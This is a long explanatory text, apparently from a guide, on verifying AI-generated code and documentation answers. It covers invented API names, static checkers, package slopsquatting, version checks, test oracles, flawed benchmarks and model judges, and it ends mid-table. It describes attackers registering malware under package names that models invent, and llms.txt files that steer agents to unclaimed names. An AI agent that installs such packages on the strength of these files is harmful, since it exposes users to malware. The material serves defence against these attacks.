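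Even a tiny mistake can be critical. In human-written documentation for Pants, a software build tool, one command had an extra slash and could not run, and the patch scored 50.

Even with a guardrail against invented commands, the grader still has to decide whether a command is real. For the pandas answer, a grader would have to rely on memory to check the claim "the code is correct for pandas 2". If the grader is given the reference page, it can check "Every parameter passed to `read_csv` appears on the attached reference page" just by comparing the code with the page.

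With criteria this specific, models grade much as people do. In a test on 20 tasks with 330 criteria, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the human reference on 310 (93.9%) and Claude Sonnet 5 on 301 (91.2%). One of the paper's authors reviewed and settled disagreements in the human reference, so these figures do not measure agreement with an independent human grader. Liu and colleagues report only overall agreement, without separate rates for missed errors and false alarms.

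A grader that applies every criterion correctly can still miss an error that no criterion covers. The researchers found that the benchmark's automatically generated rubrics covered 220 of 242 criteria that project maintainers had approved, omitted 17 and conflicted with five.

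## Checking names, parameters and versions against documentation

To check whether something exists, a reviewer needs its exact name, the version in use and the official list that should contain it. For the pandas answer, the command `pip show pandas` prints the installed version, and the reviewer then opens the `read_csv` reference page for that version. A web search often leads to the page for the newest release instead, which may list different parameters. The first three claims in the answer turn out as follows:

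| Claim about pandas 2 | What the official documentation shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `read_csv` accepts `skip_bad_lines=True` | The parameter list has `skip_blank_lines` and `on_bad_lines`, but no `skip_bad_lines` | False (fabrication) |
| `read_csv` still accepts `error_bad_lines=False` | Version 1.3 deprecated the parameter, and the release notes for 2.0.0 record its removal | False (outdated) |
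| `on_bad_lines="skip"` is a valid setting | The entry for `on_bad_lines` includes `"skip"` among the permitted values | True |

The pandas 2 page lists neither `skip_bad_lines` nor `error_bad_lines`. A reviewer has to check the older documentation to learn that `error_bad_lines` worked until 2023 and `skip_bad_lines` never existed. The difference matters to the user because an outdated name usually has an official replacement. When the pandas developers deprecated `error_bad_lines` (kept it working but warned people to stop using it), they named `on_bad_lines` as its successor. An invented name has no successor, so the reviewer has to work out what the parameter was meant to do.

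The fourth claim, that the setting also drops short rows, needs a separate check.

### Automating the lookup

A program can do the same lookup for every name in a piece of code. *Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a checker for Android apps that have to replace deprecated calls with newer ones. The checker reads the official specification, a set of XML files that comes with the Android development kit, and builds a symbol table listing each class's constants and methods, including inherited ones. It then parses the generated code into a tree and looks up the code's names in the table.

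A direct lookup is enough for constants and classes. Methods take more work because the same name may be valid in one class and missing from another, and programmers often chain calls, as in `f.g().h()`. The checker goes through a chain from left to right. It determines the type of `f` and looks for `g` among that type's methods. It then finds `g`'s return type in the table and looks for `h` among the methods of that type. It flags any method that the current type lacks, and any call on the result of a method that returns nothing.

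One of the test cases involved sound playback. Older apps set the kind of sound by passing a single number to `setAudioStreamType`. The replacement, `setAudioAttributes`, takes an `AudioAttributes` object built with the helper class `AudioAttributes.Builder`. A model asked to make this change called `setStreamType` on the builder and used a constant named `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`. The checker looks up the constant directly and finds no such entry under `AudioAttributes` in the table. For the method, it first determines that the object is a `Builder`, then finds no `setStreamType` among the builder's methods. A search for the name across the whole specification might have found it in another class and accepted the call.

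To correct this example, Tileria and colleagues suggest calling `setUsage` with the constant `CONTENT_TYPE_MUSIC`, but this is an error that the table would not catch. Both names exist, but according to Android's reference, `setUsage` takes constants that begin with `USAGE_`, while content types belong in `setContentType`. Both kinds of constant are integers, and the value for music as a content type is also the value for voice communication as a usage. The code would therefore compile and pass the name check, but it would label music as voice communication.

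To test the checker, the researchers had two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5 32B and Codestral 22B, each carry out 51 migrations. Two of them labelled the results by hand and found invented names in 26 of Qwen's patches and 21 of Codestral's. For comparison, the researchers asked a language model, gpt-5-mini, to find the same errors.

| Checker | Model that wrote the code | Precision | Recall |
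|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hallucination Inspector | Qwen2.5 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Hallucination Inspector | Codestral | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| gpt-5-mini as judge | Qwen2.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| gpt-5-mini as judge | Codestral | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The symbol table produced no false flags on 55 patches without invented names, but with so few patches, the true false-flag rate could still be as high as about 5%. The judge raised 8 false flags on Qwen's patches and 10 on Codestral's, and missed 8 faulty patches from each model.

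The comparison is slightly uneven. The judge saw the old code, the patch, and the signatures of the old and new methods, but not the specification of the helper classes where many of the errors occurred. It was also a small model from 2025, and it got credit only if its explanation matched the human label. Its published error counts imply 24 and 18 faulty patches instead of 26 and 21, so the researchers seem to have scored the two checkers on slightly different sets. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap in precision, but the experiment provides little evidence of how well a current model would do if given the specification.

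Most of the checker's misses were calls that used a real method name with the wrong argument types. It also had trouble with callbacks, which are methods that the app defines and Android calls. It was not meant to find every bad patch, and 15 of Codestral's 36 invalid migrations contained no invented names.

The older method of grading generated code by its similarity to a correct solution doesn't work for invented names, because one wrong word can break an otherwise perfect patch. Tileria and colleagues found that one patch with an invented name scored nearly 0.96 out of 1 on CodeBLEU, a common similarity measure. Qwen's patches with invented names had a slightly higher median score (0.844) than those without (0.827).

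### How much static analysis catches in Python

Hallucination Inspector uses static analysis, which examines code without running it. Static analysis is easier in Java, the language of the Android tests, than in Python, where programmers don't have to declare what type of value a variable holds. Miranda-Pena and colleagues measured how well it works in Python. They collected answers from six models to three sets of programming problems that require libraries, and ran two widely used type checkers, Mypy and Pyright, on the code. They also asked the language model o3-mini whether each program would run, without giving it any documentation.

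The paper's summary gives 8.1–40% as the share of responses with non-existent library features, but its detailed results cast doubt on that range. For the three small models, the share is 5.4–22.2%, and 8.1% appears as the share of GPT-4's errors on one benchmark, not of its responses.

Pyright was the best static tool overall. The table shows recall on non-existent features for Pyright and o3-mini. The larger models were Claude 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several years old.

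| Benchmark | Larger models: Pyright | Larger models: o3-mini | Small models: Pyright | Small models: o3-mini | Estimated ceiling for static tools |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DS-1000 | 75–85% | 26–29% | 39–52% | 45–78% | 77% |
| Odex | 26–71% | 8–11% | 30–36% | 2–34% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 14–24% | 14–15% | 27–44% | 15–50% | 48.5% |

Pyright's recall ranged from 14% to 85%, depending on the benchmark and the model that wrote the code. Its recall was much higher than o3-mini's on most of the larger models' code, but o3-mini often had higher recall on the small models' code, where the errors may have been cruder.

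Even these figures overstate how well the static tools work. When the researchers inspected 200 hallucinated responses from each benchmark, the type checkers had often flagged the right program for the wrong reason, which would have led a reviewer to look in the wrong place. On DS-1000, Mypy or Pyright flagged 56.7% of the sample but identified the actual fault in only 37.6%. On Odex, the figures were 19.0% and 4.0%. The tools also often flagged correct code. Only about a third of the GPT-4 programs that Pyright flagged on BigCodeBench had any error.

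The estimated ceilings come from the same sample. For each error, the researchers judged whether an improved static tool could plausibly have caught it. Some misses were fixable. For example, selecting one column of a pandas table gives a different type of object from selecting two, and a better tool could track this. Other errors depend on information that isn't in the code. A static tool can detect that a program filters a table, but not whether any rows will remain, because that depends on the data. If the user asks for a function that processes a "dataset" without saying whether it is a table or an array, no tool can determine from the code which one the user had.

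*Detecting and Fixing API Misuses of Data Science Libraries* (Galappaththi, Ribeiro and Nadi, 2025) gives an example of an error that a reviewer can miss even after checking the documentation, although every name is real and the documentation describes the behavior. In the Python library scikit-learn, `SimpleImputer` with `strategy="mean"` replaces each missing value in a table with the average of its column. A column with no values has no average, and according to the documentation, `SimpleImputer` drops it. A program that tries to read the second column afterward crashes if that was the empty one. The same program works on any file where that column contains at least one number, so a reviewer has to know both the rule and the data.

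Many misuses don't break any documented rule. Of the 38 that Galappaththi and colleagues reproduced from Stack Overflow posts and GitHub commits, only 18 involved a function whose documentation stated the relevant constraint. For these, showing a model the rule helped somewhat. Llama 3.1 405B identified 58% from the code alone, 68% with the rule, and 79% with the rule and a description of the data. With so few cases, each increase represents about two more misuses identified.

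### Why a registered package can still be the wrong one

Checking that a package exists is not enough, because someone may have registered a name that a model invented. PyPI and npm, the public registries for Python and JavaScript packages, let people upload a package under any unused name without prior review. Attackers can query models to collect invented names and publish malware under them, which is known as slopsquatting.

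Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement in *We Have a Package for You!*. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and compared the packages named in them with the registries' lists. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open-source models didn't exist. The models invented 205,474 different names. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) reported in a later summary, *Package Hallucinations*, that about 45% of the invented names came back every time they repeated the prompt. An attacker can therefore predict which names are worth registering.

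*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Of the packages they mentioned, 3.6–5.0% were invented, about the same as for the best commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek's open-weight model was no longer worse than the others. All five models invented the same 104 names, so a malicious package registered under one of those names could reach users of several companies' products. Churilov estimates that a survey of this size costs about $1,160.

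These rates apply to models that answer from memory. An agent that can search the registry may do better, and stronger models have come out since. But the questions had been public since January 2025, so they may have been in the models' training data, which would make the measured rates too low.

So far, attackers seem to have used few of these names. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, someone had registered 25 (about 1%) roughly six months later. At least one of the new packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who registered the names to keep attackers away. It is more worrying that at least 23 package names the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries then removed.

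A harmless experiment showed that people do install such packages. According to the security company Aikido, a researcher named Lanyado registered the invented name `huggingface-cli`, and the package got more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the install command into the instructions for one of its public projects. In August 2026, Loupia reported in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* that attackers had published nearly 800 malicious npm packages within 48 hours, under plausible names of the kind that models invent. The style of the names doesn't prove that any model recommends the packages. The malware ran when a program imported the package, so blocking installation scripts would not have stopped it.

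A registered package can also be harmless but wrong for the task. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, gives the example of a model recommending `pip install tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files. The command works, but it installs an unrelated program that formats text tables and was last updated in 2012. The PDF tool is called `tabula-py`.

Starting from the project is therefore safer than starting from the name. The reviewer finds the library's official website or code repository and compares the install command there with the one in the answer. Comparing them letter by letter matters because more than half of the 104 shared names in Churilov's study differed from a registered package's name by a single character.

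The package's registry page offers further evidence. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) trained a classifier to recognise suspicious Python packages from ten features. Two of them, the number of maintainers and whether there was a link to GitHub, accounted for 82% of its decisions, and a hand-written rule using two features did just as well. These signs help identify abandoned or careless packages but are less useful against a determined attacker, who, as Spracklen and colleagues point out, can write convincing instructions, set up a fake documentation site and create a GitHub repository. They recommend that a person approve every new package and that projects record a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each one. The hash guarantees that later installations use the approved file, but the person may still have been wrong to approve it.

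Documentation can also be wrong, as Alibaba's instructions were. Some websites now provide an `llms.txt` file to guide AI systems through their documentation. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported that researchers had found references to unclaimed names in these files on 120 domains. An agent that follows such a file could install whatever an attacker later publishes under one of those names. Before installing a package, the reviewer should check that the official page and the registry list the same publisher.

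### Checking the version

Some names that look invented are real but outdated. Miranda-Pena and colleagues treat `tf.Session()`, `from sklearn.externals import joblib` and the parameter `use_line_collection` as imaginary. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, had `tf.Session()` until version 2, scikit-learn supported the `joblib` import until version 0.23, and the plotting library Matplotlib accepted `use_line_collection` for several releases. All three fail in a current installation, so flagging them is correct. But calling them fabrications hides the quickest way to fix them, which is to look up the official replacement.

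When a name is missing from the documentation for the installed version, the reviewer can search for it in the library's release notes, or changelog. If the name is listed under removals, the claim is outdated, and that entry or the last documentation page that included the name often gives a replacement. For `tf.Session`, TensorFlow's migration guide gives `tf.compat.v1.Session` as the direct substitute. For the scikit-learn import, the fix is to install `joblib` as a separate package and import it directly. If the name appears in no version, it is probably fabricated.

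It is better to take a replacement from this official record than to ask a model for one. A model that suggested a removed function may have been trained on material written before the change, so its second suggestion may be just as outdated.

A name can also stay the same while its meaning changes. Helm 3 and Helm 4 both have a `--post-renderer` option, so searching for the name would not catch the outdated instruction to pass it a program. The reviewer has to read the option's documentation and check the release notes for changes to defaults and input types. Deprecated features are also easy to miss because they still appear in the reference and still work, but an answer that relies on them may fail after the next upgrade.

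Finally, reviewers should make sure that the user will run the version they checked. The command `pip install pandas` normally fetches the newest release that works with the user's version of Python, and that release may not be the one the answer was written for. Adding an exact version number (called pinning), as in `pip install pandas==2.2.3`, prevents this. A pinned version eventually stops receiving security fixes, and whoever updates it has to check the affected claims again.

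### When the lookup itself is wrong

A name missing from a list may still be real, because lists can be incomplete or out of date. Earlier versions of Churilov's study compared package names with lists from 2025. The final version checked them against the live registries, which lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions removed, 51 referred to packages that already existed when the model named them but were missing from the old lists.

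Most of the others (189) were correct import statements. In Python, a package's import name can differ from its install name. For example, `Pillow` is imported as `PIL`, and `opencv-python` as `cv2`. A checker that looks for a package called `cv2` will wrongly flag it as made up.

This confusion also affects Raj and Sahu's most striking result. Their checker raised 179 flags on code from small models, 90 of them for names that exist on PyPI. They describe these packages as squats, meaning packages registered to exploit a name, or as low-quality lookalikes. However, 54 of the 90 flags were for `pil`, `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`, which are the correct import names of well-known libraries. The checker collected names from import statements as well as install commands, so many of these flags may have been on correct code.

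Raj and Sahu did have a table for translating import names into package names, but the checker consulted it only if PyPI had no package under the original name. This rule is sensible because without it, an attacker who registered `cv2` would benefit from the reputation of `opencv-python`. But someone had already registered `pil`, so the checker never used the correct translation for that name. Churilov avoids this problem by accepting a name that appears only in import statements if it belongs to a real package. A name in an install command has to match the registry exactly, because the command will fetch whatever is registered under that name.

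A registry check can also wrongly flag modules that come with the programming language, such as Python's `json`, because nobody needs to install them. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the average rate of invented Python packages was 32.3% without a correction for built-in modules and 24.7% with it. A company's internal packages can be falsely flagged too, since they don't appear in a public registry.

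Sometimes the checker misreads the answer. An early version of Raj and Sahu's tool picked up words from ordinary sentences, and a participant in their user study found that it took "and" in "Install requests, flask and pandas" for a package. At first, on 79% of prompts, the model ran out of attempts before producing code with no flagged names. This fell to 57% after the researchers corrected how the tool extracted names, and to 30% after they added the translation table and updated the classifier's software. The prompt sets only partly overlapped, but much of the apparent hallucination seems to have been due to the checker's errors.

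Documentation of functions has gaps too. Miranda-Pena and colleagues built a third checker from the descriptions that library authors include in their code. It flagged the valid TensorFlow type `tf.int32` because those descriptions didn't cover it. Cipollone and colleagues found that some Python functions accept arguments that their official signatures don't list. A language-model judge that relies on incomplete documentation can also flag valid code.

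A name missing from a list is strong evidence of fabrication only if the list is complete and current. Churilov counted a package as absent only if two separate services for the registry both failed to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and recorded it as unknown if they disagreed. For a single function or parameter, a reviewer can look in the source code of the installed version or use Python's `help` function. For example, `help(pandas.read_csv)` prints the function's parameters in the copy that the user will run.

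## Running the code to test what the answer says

The last claim in the pandas answer is that `on_bad_lines="skip"` also drops rows with too few fields. The pandas reference page defines a bad line as one with too many fields, which suggests that the claim is false. A reviewer can confirm this with a file that has one normal row, one short row and one long row:

```python
from io import StringIO
import pandas as pd

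data = "a,b,c\n1,2,3\n4,5\n6,7,8,9\n"
df = pd.read_csv(StringIO(data), on_bad_lines="skip")
print(df)
assert len(df) == 1, "a malformed row is still in the table"
```

If the claim were true, only the normal row would remain and the script would finish without an error. Instead, the script prints this table and stops at the assertion:

```
   a  b    c
0  1  2  3.0
1  4  5  NaN
```

Pandas dropped the long row but kept the short one, filling the empty place with `NaN` (a missing value), as its user guide describes. Without the assertion, the script would have finished normally, so working code can come with a false explanation. The short rows would also be hard to find later, because once loaded they look the same as complete rows with an empty last field.

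The same procedure works for most claims about how code behaves. The reviewer writes down what should happen if the claim is true, then builds the smallest input that would give a different result if it were false. An assertion makes the script fail if the claim is false. If the input has only three rows, anyone can work out the right result by hand.

The next step is to try edge cases, such as an empty file or an unusual first row. Moving the long row to the top of this file changes the result. According to the user guide, if the data has one more column than the header, pandas uses the first column as row labels. It would therefore keep the long row and shift the values in the normal row one heading to the left. A reviewer who put the long row first might wrongly conclude that `"skip"` does nothing.

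The result also depends on which parser pandas uses, and the script used the default one. With `engine="pyarrow"`, pandas uses the Apache Arrow library, and the code in pandas' *arrow_parser_wrapper.py* sets that library to skip every row it cannot parse. According to Apache Arrow's documentation, this includes any row with the wrong number of columns, so the short row should be skipped too. The claim is false for the call in the answer but probably true with `engine="pyarrow"`, so the reviewer should record which call they ran.

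### Preparing a safe environment

Running suggested code is riskier than reading it, so it is best to use a disposable environment, such as a virtual machine or a container, with no passwords, access keys or real data in it. A Python virtual environment isn't enough because it only keeps packages separate, and the code can still read the user's files and use the network. Containers share the host operating system's kernel, so a virtual machine is safer for code that may be malicious. If the test doesn't need the network, the reviewer can disconnect the environment from it after installing the dependencies.

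The reviewer should check package names before running an install command, because installing a package can run its code. The options `--only-binary :all:` in pip and `--ignore-scripts` in npm prevent most code from running during installation, but they don't stop malware that runs when the package is imported. Some answers recommend passing a downloaded script straight to the shell, as in `curl … | sh`. It is safer to save the script and read it before running it.

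Many commands that delete or overwrite data have a preview option. For example, `git clean -n` lists the files that `git clean` would delete. The reviewer should look this option up too, because the model may have invented it, and a program that ignores unknown options would carry out the real command. In some databases, a reviewer can run a change inside a transaction and then roll it back, but MySQL commits `DROP TABLE` immediately. Testing on a copy is better than relying on a preview or a rollback.

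The test environment should have the same library versions as the user's. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 Python files that models had written for frameworks such as LangChain, which is used to build applications on language models, and found import errors in 84 of them. In 81 files, the code imported something real from the wrong place, and in 25 it imported something that didn't exist. In a separate example, GPT-5.2 imported `PyPDFLoader` from `langchain.document_loaders`, but recent versions keep it in `langchain_community.document_loaders`. Such a line can work with an old version and fail with a new one. The researchers chose frameworks that change quickly, so the error rate is probably lower for stable libraries.

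A run can fail even when the answer is right, because the environment may lack a package or have the wrong permissions. The reviewer can rule this out by first running something known to work, such as loading a well-formed file.

### What a successful run proves

If a program runs without an error, the names used in the lines that ran exist in the installed version. Python looks up most names only when it reaches them, so an invented function in error-handling code goes unnoticed until something else fails.

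If the program also passes its tests, it gave the expected results for the inputs in those tests, but the accompanying explanation can still be false. Suppose an answer advises sorting a pandas table before calling `groupby`, "because `groupby` only combines neighbouring rows". The code runs and the totals are correct, so the program would pass any reasonable test. But the explanation describes a different function, `itertools.groupby` from Python's standard library. The pandas function combines matching rows wherever they are.

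To test an explanation, the reviewer has to change the part of the code that supposedly matters. Here, that means removing the sort and running the code on unsorted data. If the totals stay the same, the explanation is false. Leaving the sort in would do little harm in this program, but the user might later "correct" other programs that were fine, or assume `itertools.groupby` works the way pandas does.

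### Proof scripts for questions about real projects

Mohammed and colleagues used short scripts to establish the right answers for RubberDuckBench, which they published in January 2026. They took 15 questions, five each for Java, Python and C++, from code reviewers' comments on 13 open source projects and reworded them so that a model could answer them. The questions ask what a project's own code or a library does, what value a variable has, or how a choice affects performance. For each question, the researchers built a minimal executable version of the relevant code, with test cases that show the right answer. They then wrote the grading rubrics, which took about 180 person-hours.

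One question concerns a C++ map, which stores values under keys. A programmer had replaced `[]` with `at` for looking up a value, and a reviewer asked why. The reason is that the lookup happens inside a method marked `const`, which must not change the object, and the compiler rejects `[]` there because it can add an entry. If a key is missing, `[]` adds a new entry while `at` raises an error. An answer that presents this difference as important loses two of the seven points, because this code never looks up a missing key.

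A few lines of C++ are enough to prove the point about `const`, because they compile with `at` and fail to compile with `[]`. Proving that the project never looks up a missing key requires more than this test, because someone has to trace where the keys come from.

The researchers asked 20 models each question three times and graded all the answers by hand. Three of the researchers graded independently and agreed almost perfectly (an intraclass correlation of 0.991, where 1 is perfect agreement). Grading by language models was less reliable, at 0.709. The models scored 60% on average. Grok 4 did best with 69%, followed by Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 with about 68% each. No model answered more than two of the 15 questions completely correctly in all three attempts. The models did worse on questions about a project's own code (55.0%) than on questions about libraries (63.7%), which they are more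 likely to have seen in training.

The average hallucination rate of 58.3% is a share of questions, although the paper's summary describes it as a share of responses. For example, o3 hallucinated on 10 of the 15 questions and Grok 4 on six. If one hallucinated answer in three attempts was enough for a question to count, the share of individual responses with hallucinations was lower. Three other models hallucinated on only seven questions each but lost most of their points for leaving things out.

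With 15 questions, each one is worth almost seven percentage points, and the researchers could not show that Grok 4 was better than the 12 models ranked below it. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The paper describes no tools that would have let the models run code. The benchmark's lasting value is its method, because a proof script remains valid however much models improve, as long as the code it tests doesn't change.

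### How tests go wrong

Every test relies on an oracle, a means of judging whether an output is correct. In the pandas script, the oracle is the expectation that one row will remain. If the oracle is faulty, wrong code can pass the test or correct code can fail it.

HumanEval, an early benchmark of 164 short Python problems, is a well-known case of tests that were too weak. One problem asked for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's solution sorted the elements but then converted them to a set, which does not keep the order. The output happened to be sorted for the inputs in the original tests, so it passed. With `[6, 8, 1]` as both lists, the function returns `[8, 1, 6]`.

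In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) found this error with a program called EvalPlus. It uses a language model to generate difficult inputs, then produces many variations of them, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. It runs each solution on these inputs and compares the results with those of a reference solution. This raised the average number of tests per problem from about 10 to 764, and the pass rates of 26 models fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on how many attempts were counted. Some of HumanEval's own reference solutions also turned out to be wrong. The models are old, but reviewers can still vary inputs by hand in the same ways to find edge cases.

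Larger benchmarks have the same weakness. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 reported problems from open source Python projects, and an agent's patch counts as a solution if it passes the project's tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened these tests. They first added tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests did not reach, then had a model write incorrect patches that still passed and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed (19.8%), and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

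In one task, agents had to change how Django, a web framework, passes a password to a database program. The password must be text, so the code has to convert any password that is a number. The original test used only the password `secret`, and 25 patches without the conversion passed.

Other estimates of such errors are lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of the passing patches were incorrect. The 19.8% figure depends on the new tests being right, and stricter tests can reject valid solutions. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that, before the main evaluation, Yu and colleagues revised or removed the added tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests were tied to details of the reference patch.

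Some of the original tests were also too narrow. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%). The audited tasks were the ones most likely to be flawed, so this is not the rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500.

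In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool read type information in Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One task's description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs.

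Models sometimes pass such tests because they have seen the solution in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that were almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the name from a later version of Django.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249. The problems included tests that were too strict and tests that checked too little. OpenAI had three experts review every candidate task for SWE-bench Verified,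 so even careful human review leaves many faulty tests in place.

A reviewer can reduce this risk by checking that the test fails on code with a deliberate error and passes on a correct solution written in a different way. The deliberate error also exposes tests whose assertions never run. If a simulator replaces real equipment, the reviewer should confirm any failure on the equipment, because the simulator may have caused it. The expected result should come from the documentation or a hand calculation, because a result copied from the program's own output would match even if that output were wrong.

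### Claims that are expensive to test

Some claims are about conditions that a small script can't reproduce. One example is a claim that a database query will stay fast with 100 million rows. A reviewer can time the query at several smaller sizes and see how the time grows. If doubling the number of rows quadruples the time, the claim is almost certainly false. Good results at smaller sizes are weaker evidence, because performance can drop suddenly once the data no longer fits in memory. The query plan, which lists the steps the database will take, helps show whether it would have to read the whole table. An important system still needs a load test at a realistic size before anyone relies on the claim.

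Rare failures are easy to miss. If a fault appears once in 1,000 runs, 100 runs have only about a 10% chance of revealing it, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000 runs. Forcing the conditions that cause the fault is usually less work. To check whether a program recovers from a lost connection, the reviewer can cut the connection halfway through a transfer. If two processes might interfere with each other, the reviewer can delay one of them to make a collision more likely.

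Running attacks can prove that code is insecure, but not that it is secure. The reviewer can try the standard attacks for that kind of code, such as typing database commands into a form field, and compare the code with the library's official security guidance. A specialist should also review the design of anything that handles passwords, payments or personal data.

Design advice is the hardest to test, because nobody can quickly find out whether splitting a program into separate services will still seem like a good idea in three years. But such advice usually rests on narrower claims that the reviewer can test, such as the claim that a message queue delivers messages in order. A small prototype of the riskiest part may answer some of the remaining questions. For the rest, the reviewer can ask someone who has run a similar system, and mark the recommendation as a judgement that no test has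 confirmed. If two options seem equally good, the one that is easier to reverse is safer.

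## How accurate language models are as judges of technical work

Running code takes time and a working environment, so many teams have a language model judge technical work just by reading it. In tests from November 2026, most judges missed fewer than 4% of the known bugs in short, self-contained programs, and their more common mistake was to reject correct code. They did much worse on some subtler defects. The studies that include explanatory text provide little evidence of how many false technical statements a judge would pass.

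### Five ways to ask for a judgement

In the simplest set-up, the judge reads a program and its specification and gives a single verdict on whether the program is correct. If the evaluators know which programs are correct, they can calculate a missed-error rate and a false-alarm rate. This set-up is also the closest to everyday review, where someone has one answer and must decide whether to use it.

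A judge can instead give a score, for example from 1 to 5. Scores suit qualities that come in degrees, such as clarity, but someone has to choose the lowest score that counts as a pass, and that choice affects both error rates. Scores can also be too coarse to separate right from wrong. In *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), ten models separately scored a correct and an incorrect program for the same problem. Depending on the model, the two programs got the same score in 37–60% of cases.

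Pairwise comparison reduces ties by showing the judge both answers and asking which is better. It measures only how well the judge ranks the answers, which may both be wrong. The accuracy of some judges changed by up to 14 percentage points depending on whether the correct program came first or second, so Jiang and colleagues ran every pair in both orders.

A rubric measures how well the judge applies each of many narrow criteria, as in Liu and colleagues' documentation benchmark.

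Evaluators can give the judge a reference answer or other evidence to check against. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) describes a judge that compared reported security flaws with evidence of known vulnerabilities. On a sample of 50 reports, it agreed with two doctoral students in security on 48 and rejected two that the students had accepted. This shows that a model can recognise a known flaw in someone else's description, but not that it could have found the flaw itself.

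### Earlier results

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions, 42 of them about programming. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one right and one wrong. Judges saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if they preferred the right answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. As a judge, GPT-4o got credit for 51% of pairs with a simple prompt and 57% with a more elaborate one.

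A judge that picked at random each time would choose the right answer in both orders for only 25% of pairs, so Tan and colleagues are too harsh when they describe such scores as little better than guessing. The pairs were also especially hard for GPT-4o because they came from questions it answered inconsistently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64% on these pairs but only 45% on pairs built from its own answers.

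Models that were good at solving programming problems weren't always good at judging other solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the coding problems but judged only 64% of the coding pairs correctly. Models that reason at length before answering did much better. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 81% overall and judged all 42 coding pairs correctly.

Jiang and colleagues made the task harder in 2025 by using contest problems and subtler errors from stronger models. Judges had to choose between two programs, two repairs of a faulty program, or two test cases. The best of 26 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 82%, while models without long reasoning stayed below 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Test cases were the hardest to judge, perhaps because the judge had to work out the expected result from the problem statement alone.

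Pairwise scores don't show how often a judge would pass a wrong program. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, measured this by asking GPT-4.1 mini to judge single Java programs and comparing its verdicts with test results. It recognised 84% of the correct programs but passed 23% of the incorrect ones. Cohen's kappa between its verdicts and the test results was 0.54, which researchers usually call moderate agreement. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

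Much smaller models, which can run on a consumer graphics card, reached 0.45–0.57 after training on labelled examples. A company that cannot send its code to an outside service could therefore train a judge about as good as GPT-4.1 mini. Newer models have since done better, at least on short programs.

### Hardware code: few missed bugs, many false alarms

Engineers describe digital circuits in languages such as Verilog and simulate the designs before manufacturing. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) contains 114 pairs of short Verilog modules. Each pair has one correct and one buggy module for the same specification. In 97 pairs, the bug was a real mistake by a code-generating model, and in the other 17, engineers inserted it by hand. Simulation confirmed which modules were correct and which were buggy.

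Twelve models each judged one module at a time, with the specification but no tools. The table gives results for nine of them. By default, the judge gave its verdict and then a short reason. In the other format, it had to trace the module's behaviour step by step before giving a verdict.

| Judge | Missed errors, verdict first | False alarms, verdict first | Missed errors, reasoning first | False alarms, reasoning first |
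|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 0.0% | 12.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% | 2.6% | 10.5% |
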